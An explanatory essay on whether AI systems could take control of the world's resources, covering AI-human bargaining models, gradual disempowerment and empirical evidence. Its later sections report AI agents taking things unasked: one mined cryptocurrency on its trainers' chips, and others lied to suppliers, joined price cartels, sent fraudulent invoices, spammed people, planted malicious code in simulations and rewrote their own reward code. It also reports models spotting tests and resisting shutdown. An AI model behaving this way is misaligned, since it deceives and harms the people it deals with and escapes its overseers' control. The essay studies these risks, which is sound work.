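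Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. No court could enforce a promise not to wipe out the other side, because there might be nobody left to bring a case. But courts can enforce small trades, and the gains from these could add up to more than a war would bring. In their model, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 trades are worth more to either side than an attack.

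They leave out discounting and think that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed for trading to beat attacking. But a sufficiently impatient AI would attack however long the trading could last. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is now the discount factor from one trade to the next, and this exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI would need a yearly discount factor of at least 0.80.

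The AI must also stand to lose something by going to war, and its strength matters most here. If it had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, a settlement would leave people with between 1 and 2 per cent. If it were certain to win and would lose nothing, it would have no reason to settle. Goldstein excludes such an AI from his analysis because a bargaining model doesn't apply to a conflict as one-sided as a person stepping on an ant-hill. Salib and Goldstein write that if the first AI considered for rights is that strong, "We are dead either way." Benson-Tilsen and Soares also expect trade only while the AI isn't much stronger than humanity.

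Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong to reach that point, because it would have to win before people could wreck the power stations and chip plants it wanted. People could even prepare a system to destroy these automatically if they lost. But Mohseni argues that this threat keeps working only if the damage grows as fast as the AI's output. Losing every power station on Earth would be a disaster for an AI that depended on them, but only a minor setback once it had solar collectors around the Sun.

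### Who sets the terms

People control resources in only one of Thompson's four cases, the one in which they can punish theft. They could then grow rich by trading with machines that do excellent science, and they could change the rules if they disliked the results. But this conclusion depends on Thompson's assumption that the AI isn't strong enough to escape punishment.

Where AIs that could overpower people compete with each other, people can choose which one to live under, but they can't remove any of them or take the land when they leave. Under a single AI that taxes them, people might live comfortably, even in plenty, but the AI decides how much they keep, and they would need its permission to turn a zinc mine into a park. Where the AI must pay in advance, people get a fair price but can't become rich, because they are protected only while their stores are nearly empty and not worth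 stealing.

People can't make the arrangement last in any of these cases. It holds only while the AI gains from it, and a better mining robot could end it. Some economists look to law instead, including Robin Hanson, who thinks people could live on what they own if AI and humans accept the same legal system. Mohseni replies that once people have no leverage, a law can bind an overpowering AI only if another AI enforces it or if the restraint is built into the AI. In the first case, people would depend on the enforcer's goals. In the second, they would still need to have aligned the AI.

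An AI that people can punish might still end up with most of the world's resources without breaking any law. It can pay for everything it takes and gradually outbid people for land and electricity.

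## Can people lose control of resources without any AI seizing them?

An AI could buy a farmer's field at the asking price without stealing anything or changing the law. If such purchases happened often enough, people could end up with little say over how the world uses its land and energy, and no way to regain it. This is one form of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy and the state, without anyone seizing power.

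*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of resources even if no AI seizes them. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and go along with decisions. AI could replace people in nearly all these roles, and in art and companionship too. Kulveit and colleagues think people could then lose their influence for good. People might even die out, because keeping billions of them well takes a great deal of land, food and energy. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He calls gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if every AI is aligned with its user and its developer.

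### Work, taxes and consent

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe how the process might begin inside a large company. An AI system does a junior employee's work slightly faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. The company first stops hiring beginners. In the next recession it dismisses its existing juniors, and as the systems improve it dismisses their managers too. Eventually the board may replace the chief executive, a step Drago and Laine call their most speculative. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because companies that keep their staff lose business to those that don't. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and the value of personal contact could slow the earlier steps.

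People who lose their wages also lose a way to influence what gets produced. Farmers grow wheat because people buy bread. If people had less to spend while AI-run companies bought ever more chips, aluminium and electricity from one another, land and power would go to supplying those companies instead.

Governments that depend on income tax have a reason to build schools, roads and honest courts, because a more productive population pays more tax. They also need soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom can refuse an order. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Fernando Borretti describes people's ability to withdraw their work as a kind of veto against a political order. If AI runs the factories and fights the wars, a general strike achieves nothing. Politicians may also rely on AI to draft new laws and interpret existing ones, until human judgement looks like a delay or a security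 risk.

Culture has faced a similar check. A creed that forbade farming would not last long, because its followers would starve or lose to their neighbours. If machines grow the food and defend the borders, a society can adopt ideas that harm people and still be rich and powerful. AI would also produce many of the stories, arguments and companions that shape what people want and whether they mind being replaced.

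Each change can speed up the others. Suppose a town gets most of its revenue from a data centre, and the centre and the local farms need the same river. The council has a financial reason to side with the centre. Some farmers give up and move away, so the town depends even more on the centre and has fewer voters who care about irrigation. AI writes the local news, the centre's advertising pays for it, and the coverage presents all this as progress. After twenty years the council still has the legal power to give the water back to farming, but doing so would bankrupt the town.

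### Oil states and Norway

Drago and Laine call the change in governments' incentives the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that economists see in many countries rich in oil or minerals. A government that gets its money from oil wells can neglect its citizens, because its income doesn't depend on their work. Drago and Laine expect AI to put large companies and every government in that position.

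To illustrate the incentive, suppose that schooling a child costs the state $100,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the state gets back $150,000. If AI does most of the work and schooling adds only $50,000 to earnings, the state gets back $15,000 and loses money on every pupil. It may still teach children, but only because somebody with influence wants them taught.

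A resource windfall doesn't have to corrupt a state that is sound to begin with. Norway is the usual example. It found oil in the 1960s, taxed the oil companies heavily, put much of the money into a public fund, and remained a democracy with good schools. Its government already answered to voters when the oil arrived. Botswana managed its diamonds fairly well for much the same reason.

But the Norwegian state still depended on its citizens as taxpayers, nurses and soldiers, and most of them worked outside the oil industry. Even the harshest oil state needs human police to break up a protest, and they sometimes refuse. AI that could do all these jobs would remove a constraint on the state that oil left in place. Norway's experience is therefore better evidence about the early years, when AI brings in a lot of money and people still do much of the work, than about a time when nobody needs their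 work.

The comparison also doesn't imply that people would be poor. Several Gulf monarchies spend oil money on free healthcare and secure jobs for their citizens while giving them little political power. People in an AI state might likewise have plenty without controlling its resources.

Drago and Laine think the curse is avoidable. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them, and later to give each person an AI that answers to them. They also want stronger democratic institutions, and defences against AI disasters so that governments have less excuse to centralise power. A pessimistic reader of the theory found it very hard to think of technology that would keep people economically relevant. The same reader doubted that voting could solve the problem, because democracy depends on the mass of people mattering to the economy and the army.

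### Living on what you own

If wages disappear, people might still live on rents, dividends and interest. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, makes this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between ever more copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. Owners don't need to be good at investing, because AI can do it for them. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people own much, so he expects power to become very concentrated, but he doesn't expect humanity as a whole to lose it.

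Mowshowitz has listed the often unstated assumptions behind such arguments. The Earth has to remain habitable. People have to remain the main owners of capital, keep control of their investments, and make sensible decisions about them, even though AI understands the markets far better than they do. Others also have to keep respecting their property claims, however large those claims become.

Whether people remain the main owners depends partly on whether AI systems can own things. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues for letting them, as do Salib and Goldstein, in the hope that AI systems with a stake in the legal system will want to preserve it. Mowshowitz objects that AI systems would earn the best returns on investment and end up with all the capital, even if everyone respected human property. The AI systems might then agree to honour one another's claims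 and ignore ours, as groups have often done when powerless people held a lot of wealth.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge compares people who hope to live on capital to the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned nearly all the capital and controlled politics. They were well placed to buy the railways and steel mills, but within one or two centuries they had become minor players. Most of the growth came from new companies in new industries, which their existing investments didn't cover. Even today, no fund can buy a share of every start-up. Many of the new companies also needed little outside money, since a founder could borrow enough for one mill and pay for the next from its profits.

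Millidge argues that unless the original owners capture all the new wealth, their share must shrink geometrically. If they keep a fraction *r* of their share each time the economy doubles, then after *n* doublings they hold *r*ⁿ of their original share, and their wealth has grown by a factor of (2*r*)ⁿ. The table starts with people owning everything and follows them through ten doublings, which make the economy 1,024 times as large.

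| Part of their share that people lose at each doubling | Share left after ten doublings | People's wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 926 times as much |
| 10% | 35% | 357 times as much |
| 50% | 0.1% | the same |

In the middle row, people become extremely rich while losing control of most of the economy. Millidge expects something like this, with living standards well above today's for a long time. But the amount of land on Earth doesn't grow, so people's access to food and living space depends more on their share of total wealth than on the amount they own. If people and AI-run companies each spent the same fraction of their wealth on land, people would get 35 per cent of it in the middle row. In the bottom row they would get a thousandth, even though the amount of wealth they own would not have fallen.

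The aristocracy is a poor guide in one respect, because other people overtook it. If the new wealth goes to human founders, humans still own it. The argument holds only if AI systems end up with the wealth, in law or in practice. Davidson sees no competitive pressure toward that, since an owner can let an AI make money unsupervised and still keep the profits.

Millidge would reply that ownership gives people less control than it seems to. Shareholders rarely know what goes on inside a company, and its managers have far more influence over what it does. AI managers would think faster and know more than human ones. Kulveit makes a similar point with Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It and its predecessors have collected money in the king's name since about the thirteenth century, but the king no longer decides how much to collect or what happens to the money.

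### If the state takes the shares

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026), Borretti doubts that even billionaires would keep what they own. He imagines an economy in which AI does all the work, the state enforces property rights, and a thin layer of shareholders sits between them. The shareholders are unnecessary in this economy, because the machines can work without them and the state can give the machines orders directly.

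A war then breaks out, and the owners object when the government requisitions their factories. The government arrests them and changes the ownership records in a database. By the next morning, generals are on the board of an arms company run by an AI. Because the AI is aligned, it follows their orders and goes back to building missiles.

States that seize property usually damage their own economies, since people work and invest less when they expect to be robbed. Borretti thinks aligned AI would remove that penalty, because it would work just as hard for the new owner. He compares such AI to bees, which go back to work after the beekeeper takes the honey.

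Such a seizure depends on the machines obeying whoever controls the state. An AI built to follow its lawful owner might refuse the generals' orders until a court had ruled, and the owners might have enough influence to prevent the seizure. Borretti recognises that his argument depends on owners lacking that influence, and he thinks the rich have less political power than people suppose. Historically, owners have sometimes prevented seizures and sometimes failed. The threat would matter more than it does today if people's work were worth nothing, because they could no longer go back to work after losing their savings, as most people can now.

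Borretti expects politicians and generals to lose control next. In a war, an AI could organise a counter-attack before anyone had woken the president, so states that leave decisions to AI would beat those that wait for people. Eventually leaders would only choose from options an AI had drawn up. He thinks this would happen without anyone wanting it, because the states that resisted would lose.

### Solar panels where the wheat was

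In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell a story in which people lose control of resources without any AI seizing them, and nearly everyone dies as a result. They present it as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. In the story, AI takes over business correspondence, humanoid robots become common, and many people begin to see them as friends. Some countries grant robots legal rights. By 2030 robots are joining the workforce as legal persons, and soon they do almost everything of economic value, so they also become the main customers and, in time, most of the electorate.

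In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is poisonous to people increases because it doesn't harm machines. People protest, but they have no money or votes, and most of them starve within a few years of the world giving up farming. Nobody set out to kill humanity, but the label "unintentional" doesn't quite fit, because the machines do kill violent protesters "as pests".

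The story's dates are too early. In the story, humanoid robots make up perhaps 2 per cent of the figures on the streets of big cities soon after 2027, which would mean about 200,000 in a city of ten million. At the growth rate Epoch AI found, manufacturers will make about 256,000 in 2027, enough for only one such city.

Solar power could plausibly outbid farming for land. One person's share of the world's cropland grows about 0.7 tonnes of wheat a year, worth less than $200. Solar panels on the same land could supply 70 kilowatts, worth about $30,000 a year at five cents a kilowatt-hour. The gap is large even after subtracting the high cost of the panels. Wheat fields survive today because there is plenty of other land for panels, buyers want only so much electricity, and planning laws protect some farms. An industry that doubled every year or two would gradually remove the first two protections.

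If hungry people still had money, they would also bid up the price of food, and farming would become profitable again. Everyone would starve only if people lost both their wealth and their influence over the government. Either one might be enough to save the farms, so it matters a lot whether losing one leads to losing the other.

### Everyone's AI does as it is told

Satellite navigation devices can cause a traffic jam even when they all work correctly, because each one gives its driver the fastest route and they all send drivers down the same village street. Similarly, every AI in the story of the town and its data centre could be doing what its operator asked. Is that a failure of alignment?

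Whether people can lose control of resources without any AI seizing them depends on whom the AI is meant to serve. Kulveit argues that they can if AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, but his argument doesn't hold if "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. Davidson thinks the weaker kind of alignment would remove most of the danger. He estimates that everyone losing power after the technical alignment problem has been solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

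A government AI that answers to the president makes a personal dictatorship much easier. But if the AI answers to the state as an institution, there may be no particular person who can redirect it, and officials could end up approving whatever it proposes. Davidson asks why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. It might, but states have often pursued their own survival or prestige at their citizens' expense.

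Even an AI with excellent values could leave people without control of resources. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that AI systems in a future economy might hand out resources to people according to what the systems think it makes sense to reward. *All Watched Over* (2026) compares this arrangement to parents who provide for their children and decide when to reward or punish them. Davidson, by contrast, argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to let well-aligned AI decide in their place. That is a reasonable view of any single decision, but people who can't take the power back have no remedy if the AI turns out to be less well aligned than they thought.

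### Advisers that tell the truth

Davidson's main reason for optimism is that people would see the danger coming. If alignment works, the leaders of the United States, China and the big AI companies will have truthful, superhumanly capable assistants that would warn them before they lost everything. Only a few dozen people would need to agree to stop, and all of them would have an enormous incentive to agree.

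Other people doubt that a warning would be enough. Governments have had detailed scientific reports on climate change for decades and have still done less than scientists recommend. AI companies already say they can't slow down alone because competitors would overtake them, and an honest adviser might only confirm this.

Davidson answers that the leaders would face one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose two companies each earn 3 a year while both keep people in charge of important decisions. If one hands those decisions to AI, it earns 5 that year, but the other then follows and both earn 1 a year after that. With a discount factor δ, keeping people in charge is worth 3/(1 − δ) and handing decisions to AI first is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping people in charge is at least as good if δ is 0.5 or more, so reasonably patient companies will cooperate.

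But if the company that moves first keeps its lead and earns 5 every year, breaking ranks is worth 5/(1 − δ), which is more than the 3/(1 − δ) from cooperating, no matter how patient the company is. Cooperation would then need a government that could punish the company, or a treaty if the rivals were states. Davidson's optimism is therefore justified if a lead can be reversed, and much less so if it can't.

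People might also choose AI advisers that don't warn them. Davidson describes a world with about twenty leading AI companies, in which most customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the long-term risks. A minority still buys truthful AI, but everyone else takes its warnings as an insult. People come to think it is fine for an AI to spend resources on its own projects, and those who object start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy falls. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected. But it requires somewhat misaligned AI, and he suspects the misalignment wouldn't last, because millions of AI researchers would be working on alignment in the meantime.

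The same disagreement arises over culture. Davidson expects people with money to keep getting the culture they want. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what they want. He gives the example of people in India and Pakistan who influence right-wing politics in America through anonymous social media accounts that they run for very little money. Another participant in the discussion thinks that even if only 1 per cent of AI writers argued for human interests and 99 per cent against them, the 1 per cent could still produce work that was nearly as entertaining, and readers might like it better.

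### Time to adapt

Unlike a sudden takeover, a slow process gives people time to respond. Governments can move taxes from wages to land, profits or consumption, and they can refuse to let AI systems own property. One critic of Kulveit and colleagues expected that politicians would still be able to change any system with obviously bad results. A co-author replied that some politicians already leave harmful systems in place, and that much of the economic damage would come from competition between companies rather than from single decisions that looked outrageous. The critic was not satisfied and asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was going hungry while the economy built golden statues to AI. The critic wanted a story, believable at every step, that ended with all people losing power, including shareholders and dictators.

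English kings became figureheads only after Parliament's side had beheaded one and overthrown another, and later monarchs gave up power knowing what had happened to those who resisted. If rulers usually lose power this way, human rulers might also fight to keep it from AI, and the process would look more like an ordinary takeover.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, objects more generally that long-range predictions of this kind stack one assumption on another, and that changing any of them could change the result. He thinks societies mostly progress by making small improvements without being able to see all the possibilities, and he rarely finds such predictions a good enough reason for decisive action now. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies one of these assumptions, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment might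 cause enough unrest or new legislation to interrupt that progress.

Krier's complaint applies equally to confident predictions that institutions will cope. Institutions have coped with many new technologies, but in every case the state still needed most people's work. Norway, the sceptics' best example, had its institutions before the oil money came. Rules about what AI may own and decide would likewise be easiest to pass while governments still depend on people's taxes and people can still strike if a government refuses.

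## What do today's AI systems show about taking resources?

People still do most of the world's work, so nobody has yet seen how machines behave once they no longer need people. But AI systems already handle money, stock and computing power, and some have taken things that nobody gave them. Such a case is stronger evidence for instrumental convergence if the system took the resource as a means to something else and its instructions didn't invite it to. A small theft by a weak system also matters more if the same disposition would do great harm in a strong one.

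### The evidence up to 2025

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of AI systems released up to mid-2025. They set aside the gradual handover of decisions to AI and concentrated on systems that might actively resist control. From earlier writing on that danger they drew eight properties to look for. (The numbers in the table add up to more than 19 because some studies cover several properties.)

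| Property | Meaning | Studies | Grade of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Misleading people in order to get something | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in, and acting on that | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Agency | Planning and acting without help | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how its training is scored | 2 | Weakly plausible |
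| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that happened to score well in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues started from existing surveys and added studies they found online up to August 2025, giving priority to influential studies directly about loss of control. They mostly left out blog posts and studies of a single model. Influential studies tend to have striking results, so the collection probably overrepresents evidence of danger.

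Three of the authors then asked of each study whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They answered each question with "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" makes a study's evidence speculative. A study needs mostly "reasonable" answers to count as highly plausible or highly implausible. Only one study met that standard, and it found that models lacked situational awareness.

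The grades describe the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities. "Weakly plausible" means that experiments have found the property but have serious flaws. The grades also depend on how strictly the graders score. With stricter scoring, only strategic deception stays weakly plausible, and most of the other properties become speculative. With more generous scoring, deception and agency become highly plausible.

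The evidence for deception is the broadest, but in most of those experiments the researchers gave the model a goal that deception would serve or nudged it strongly towards deceiving. In an experiment on reward hacking, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. In less than 1 per cent of later trials, the models rewrote the program that scored them, which nobody had trained them to do. Further training didn't eliminate this behaviour. It is unclear whether ordinary training would produce it.

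The eight properties don't include acquiring resources. The nearest is self-preservation, which both studies tested by putting models in an emergency. In one, Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in scenarios where a harmful act was the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal. Some of the models reasoned about what was good for the company they worked for, which is not the same as wanting to survive. Neither study tested whether a model that faced no emergency would gather money or computing power in advance, as Omohundro's chess robot would.

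### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The best-documented case of an AI taking a resource unasked was an accident. A team was using reinforcement learning to train a programming agent called ROME on Alibaba's cloud computing service. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Early one morning, the cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's own servers. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on ROME, reports that they first suspected a misconfigured server or an intruder.

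The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with their own logs, they found that the agent had started the activity itself while using its tools and running code. Among other things, it had used the team's graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency, which took computing power away from training and raised the team's costs.

Nobody had prompted the agent to mine, and its tasks didn't require it. That makes the case more informative than most laboratory experiments, where researchers build an incentive to misbehave into the scenario. The agent also used real chips that someone else was paying for.

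It is much less clear whether the agent wanted the coins for anything. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, but Omohundro's robot robs banks because it can spend the money on chess books, and no one has reported anything ROME could have bought to help with its programming tasks. The agent may just have come across mining by trying commands, since reinforcement learning makes an agent try many of them and the internet text that language models learn from includes plenty of instructions for mining with spare chips. The paper doesn't say how many times the agent mined, so it is hard to tell whether this was a settled habit or a few stray experiments.

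The explanation may not matter much to the people who own the chips. An agent that ran a country's data centres and behaved the same way could waste a great deal of electricity, even if using it served no goal. The team also learned about the mining from security alerts, not from their measures of training progress, so an agent can score well while taking resources for something other than its task. They responded by writing training examples in which an agent encounters a hidden security risk and acts safely.

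### A year with a vending machine

Tests in which a model runs a business give much more data. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, a model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has a year to make money. It looks for suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The instructions tell the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance".

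The first version of *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) was designed to test whether models could keep a long task on track and whether they could acquire capital, which an AI would have to do in many of the scenarios that worry people. Every model tested had some runs that failed, for example because it forgot its orders or misread a delivery schedule. Models have since become much better at running a vending business, and the record on the second version has risen by about $800 a month.

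The next table gives the models' average year-end balances and what they did to get them, as reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of this conduct occurred in "arena" games, in which several models run competing vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Developer | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 | Never lied |
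| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, made it a policy to hide duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

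Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its written reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused. Opus then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

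Here the prompt did invite the pursuit of money, and money was the final score rather than a means to anything else, so a large balance is not evidence of instrumental convergence. The lies are more interesting because nobody asked for them. In Theorem 3's terms, the prompt supplied the goal, and the model's behaviour shows how much weight it gave to anyone else's interests. Opus 5.5 gave very little weight to its suppliers' interests, but it seems to have given some weight to fair competition.

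This is still far from taking farmland, because human buyers often bluff about rival quotes and these suppliers were simulated. Astra earned the most and never lied, though five models are too few to show whether honesty raises earnings.

Good conduct in a shop may not carry over to other work. In simulations run by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, the same Astra created fake identities and slipped malicious code into open-source software projects. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, notes that no real systems were involved. Access to other people's software is also a resource, often a more useful one than cash. The 29.2% figure doesn't measure how far Astra went beyond its instructions.

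The arena games also bear on whether people could rely on an AI's promises. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Breaking up a cartel is good for customers, but Goldstein worries about trading partners that break an agreement once they can earn more by doing so.

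### Shops with real customers

With real money the results are far less impressive. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* describes the experiment as close to success but full of curious failures. For a second phase, Anthropic gave the AI shopkeeper software for keeping track of customers and added machines in New York and London. After that, the business rarely had a week in which it lost money. However, its customers included Anthropic's own staff, who had asked for the machines.

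AI systems have had a harder time selling to strangers. On 30 November 2026, three of the strongest public models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. They had bank accounts, debit cards and web hosting, and could come up with their own products. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models had to give refunds readily and could not send unsolicited messages.

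All fifteen businesses lost money. The figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* work out as follows.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little, spending only about $65 per business on advertising and selling nothing. Few human founders would turn a profit in 77 hours either, so the test is weak evidence of what these models could do in a year. But it showed no sign of a model turning a small amount of money into a large one.

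A looser experiment produced worse behaviour. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it, so it switched to invoices, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and spammed them. None of the seven models had earned anything after 72 hours.

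Qwen's invoices come closer to theft than a bluff about soda prices, and they went to real people. The prompt invited money-making without limit, though it didn't mention fraud. Greater ability would also clearly have made things worse in this case. The invoices did no lasting harm because Bottleneck Labs voided them at once, but a more persuasive system that nobody was watching might have collected the money.

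Most of the seven agents, however, chose to sleep more than half the time, even though their instructions gave them an open-ended goal. One slept for more than 40 hours in a row. A paperclip maximiser would not do that, and neither would the agent in Theorem 3, which never passes up a gain.

The seven agents also failed to cover their costs, using about $2,800 of computing and earning nothing. In the vending simulation, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra made a profit of about $15,000 on $810 of computing. An AI acting for itself would have to cover its running costs before it could accumulate anything, unless it used someone else's chips, as ROME did.

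### Models that notice the test

Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 while running its simulated vending machine, and recalled reading the paper about the test, including how the simulation sets demand for each product. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Fable took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. Fable placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, haggled weakly and came twelfth.

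The grade that Uuk and colleagues gave to situational awareness therefore looks out of date. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of the related model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behavioural tests, it found signs in 43 per cent of the transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32 per cent. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company offers little estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

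A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real company's money, or worse, because cheating an imaginary supplier hurts nobody. Fable's suspicions seem mainly to have made it timid. This is less of a concern with ROME's mining and Qwen's invoices because the chips and the strangers were real, though either model might have believed they weren't.

### Early signs or misread instructions?

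Someone who accepts the argument from instrumental convergence can see early signs of it in these cases. ROME took computing power that nobody had offered it. Models with a goal of maximising money have lied, formed cartels and sent false bills when doing so looked useful. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes earlier Claude models as "power-seeking". The company thinks that models misbehave if their training rewarded misbehaviour, and then excuse it to themselves because they don't seem to want to think of themselves as bad. If that is right, the problem lies in the training, and a better prompt can't remove it.

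Alternatively, these systems may mostly do what they are told and sometimes misjudge what that includes. A model told that only its bank balance counts may treat the exercise as a game in which bluffing is allowed, like poker. Uuk and colleagues cite Summerfield and others, who warn that researchers studying scheming AI may be seeing strategy in text that imitates strategic people, just as ape-language researchers in the 1970s saw grammar in chimpanzees' gestures.

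The second reading fits the business tests better. The models were instructed to make money, but they gave up easily and often refrained from actions that would have made money. This reading fits ROME badly, since mining wasn't a misreading of any instruction. But the first reading doesn't fit ROME well either, unless the coins served some further goal.

So far, AI models have not consistently behaved better as they have become more capable. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that the model took part in fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models, showed none of their deception, and earned less. Two weeks later, Fable 5 returned to the earlier models' behavior. Opus 5 joined cartels at every opportunity, but Opus 5.5 never did. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Sol lied where Astra had not. Conduct has swung back and forth while ability has mostly risen, which suggests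 that conduct depends more on the details of training than on capability.

That supports Thorstad's view that an AI doesn't get its goals at random and that developers can shape them. But it also suggests that developers have limited control over the result, because a company that could reliably train honesty into a model would presumably not lose it in the next one. This hardly matters when a model is running a vending machine, since the developer can correct the fault a few months later. If a system were too powerful to correct, people would have to live with whichever version they happened to get.

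Even if the second reading is right, powerful systems may not be safe, because a small concern for others may stop restraining an AI once it has more to gain. Today, an AI told to maximise profit can gain a few cents on a soda by lying, but if it controlled robots and factories, it might gain a river or a province by pushing people aside.

An experiment could distinguish the two readings, but nobody seems to have run it well. Researchers would give a capable agent a task unrelated to money, leave money and computing power within reach without mentioning either, and see whether the agent takes them and what it does with them. ROME's trainers came close to this by accident. Doing it deliberately, with a model capable enough for the result to matter and a setting realistic enough that the model behaves as it would outside a test, would risk the loss the experiment is meant to study. Uuk and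 colleagues suspect that, for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to get evidence of that quality.

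## What do the abundance scenarios promise, and what do they assume?

*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) describes a future in which AI systems do nearly all work and make nearly everything cheap. It starts from the fact that labour is the main cost at many stages of production. If a solar-powered robot builds a house from materials it digs up on the site, the house costs little more than the robot's rent. If other robots made that robot, the rent is low too. However, the model from OpenAI, the company Altman heads, lost money on all five of the online businesses it started in November 2026.

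Moore's law is the observation that, for decades, computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asks readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. Something that costs $1,000 now would cost about $31 after ten years and less than $1 after twenty.

Altman thinks power will shift from workers to owners, and that most people will end up worse off than today unless policy changes. He therefore proposes taxing companies and land and paying the proceeds to every adult citizen. He thinks life will get better if AI creates the wealth and governments distribute it, and he sets no condition on what the AI would be trying to do.

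In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024), the head of Anthropic, puts more weight on discovery than on prices. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, each ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. They would have no bodies, but they could direct robots, laboratory equipment and people. He expects them to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years, and thinks life expectancy might double to 150. For poor countries, his dream scenario is growth of 20 per cent a year, which would make an economy six times as large in a decade.

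Discoveries can make things cheap because much of the work goes into making the discovery. A new drug may take a decade of research and trials, but the pills often cost very little to make.

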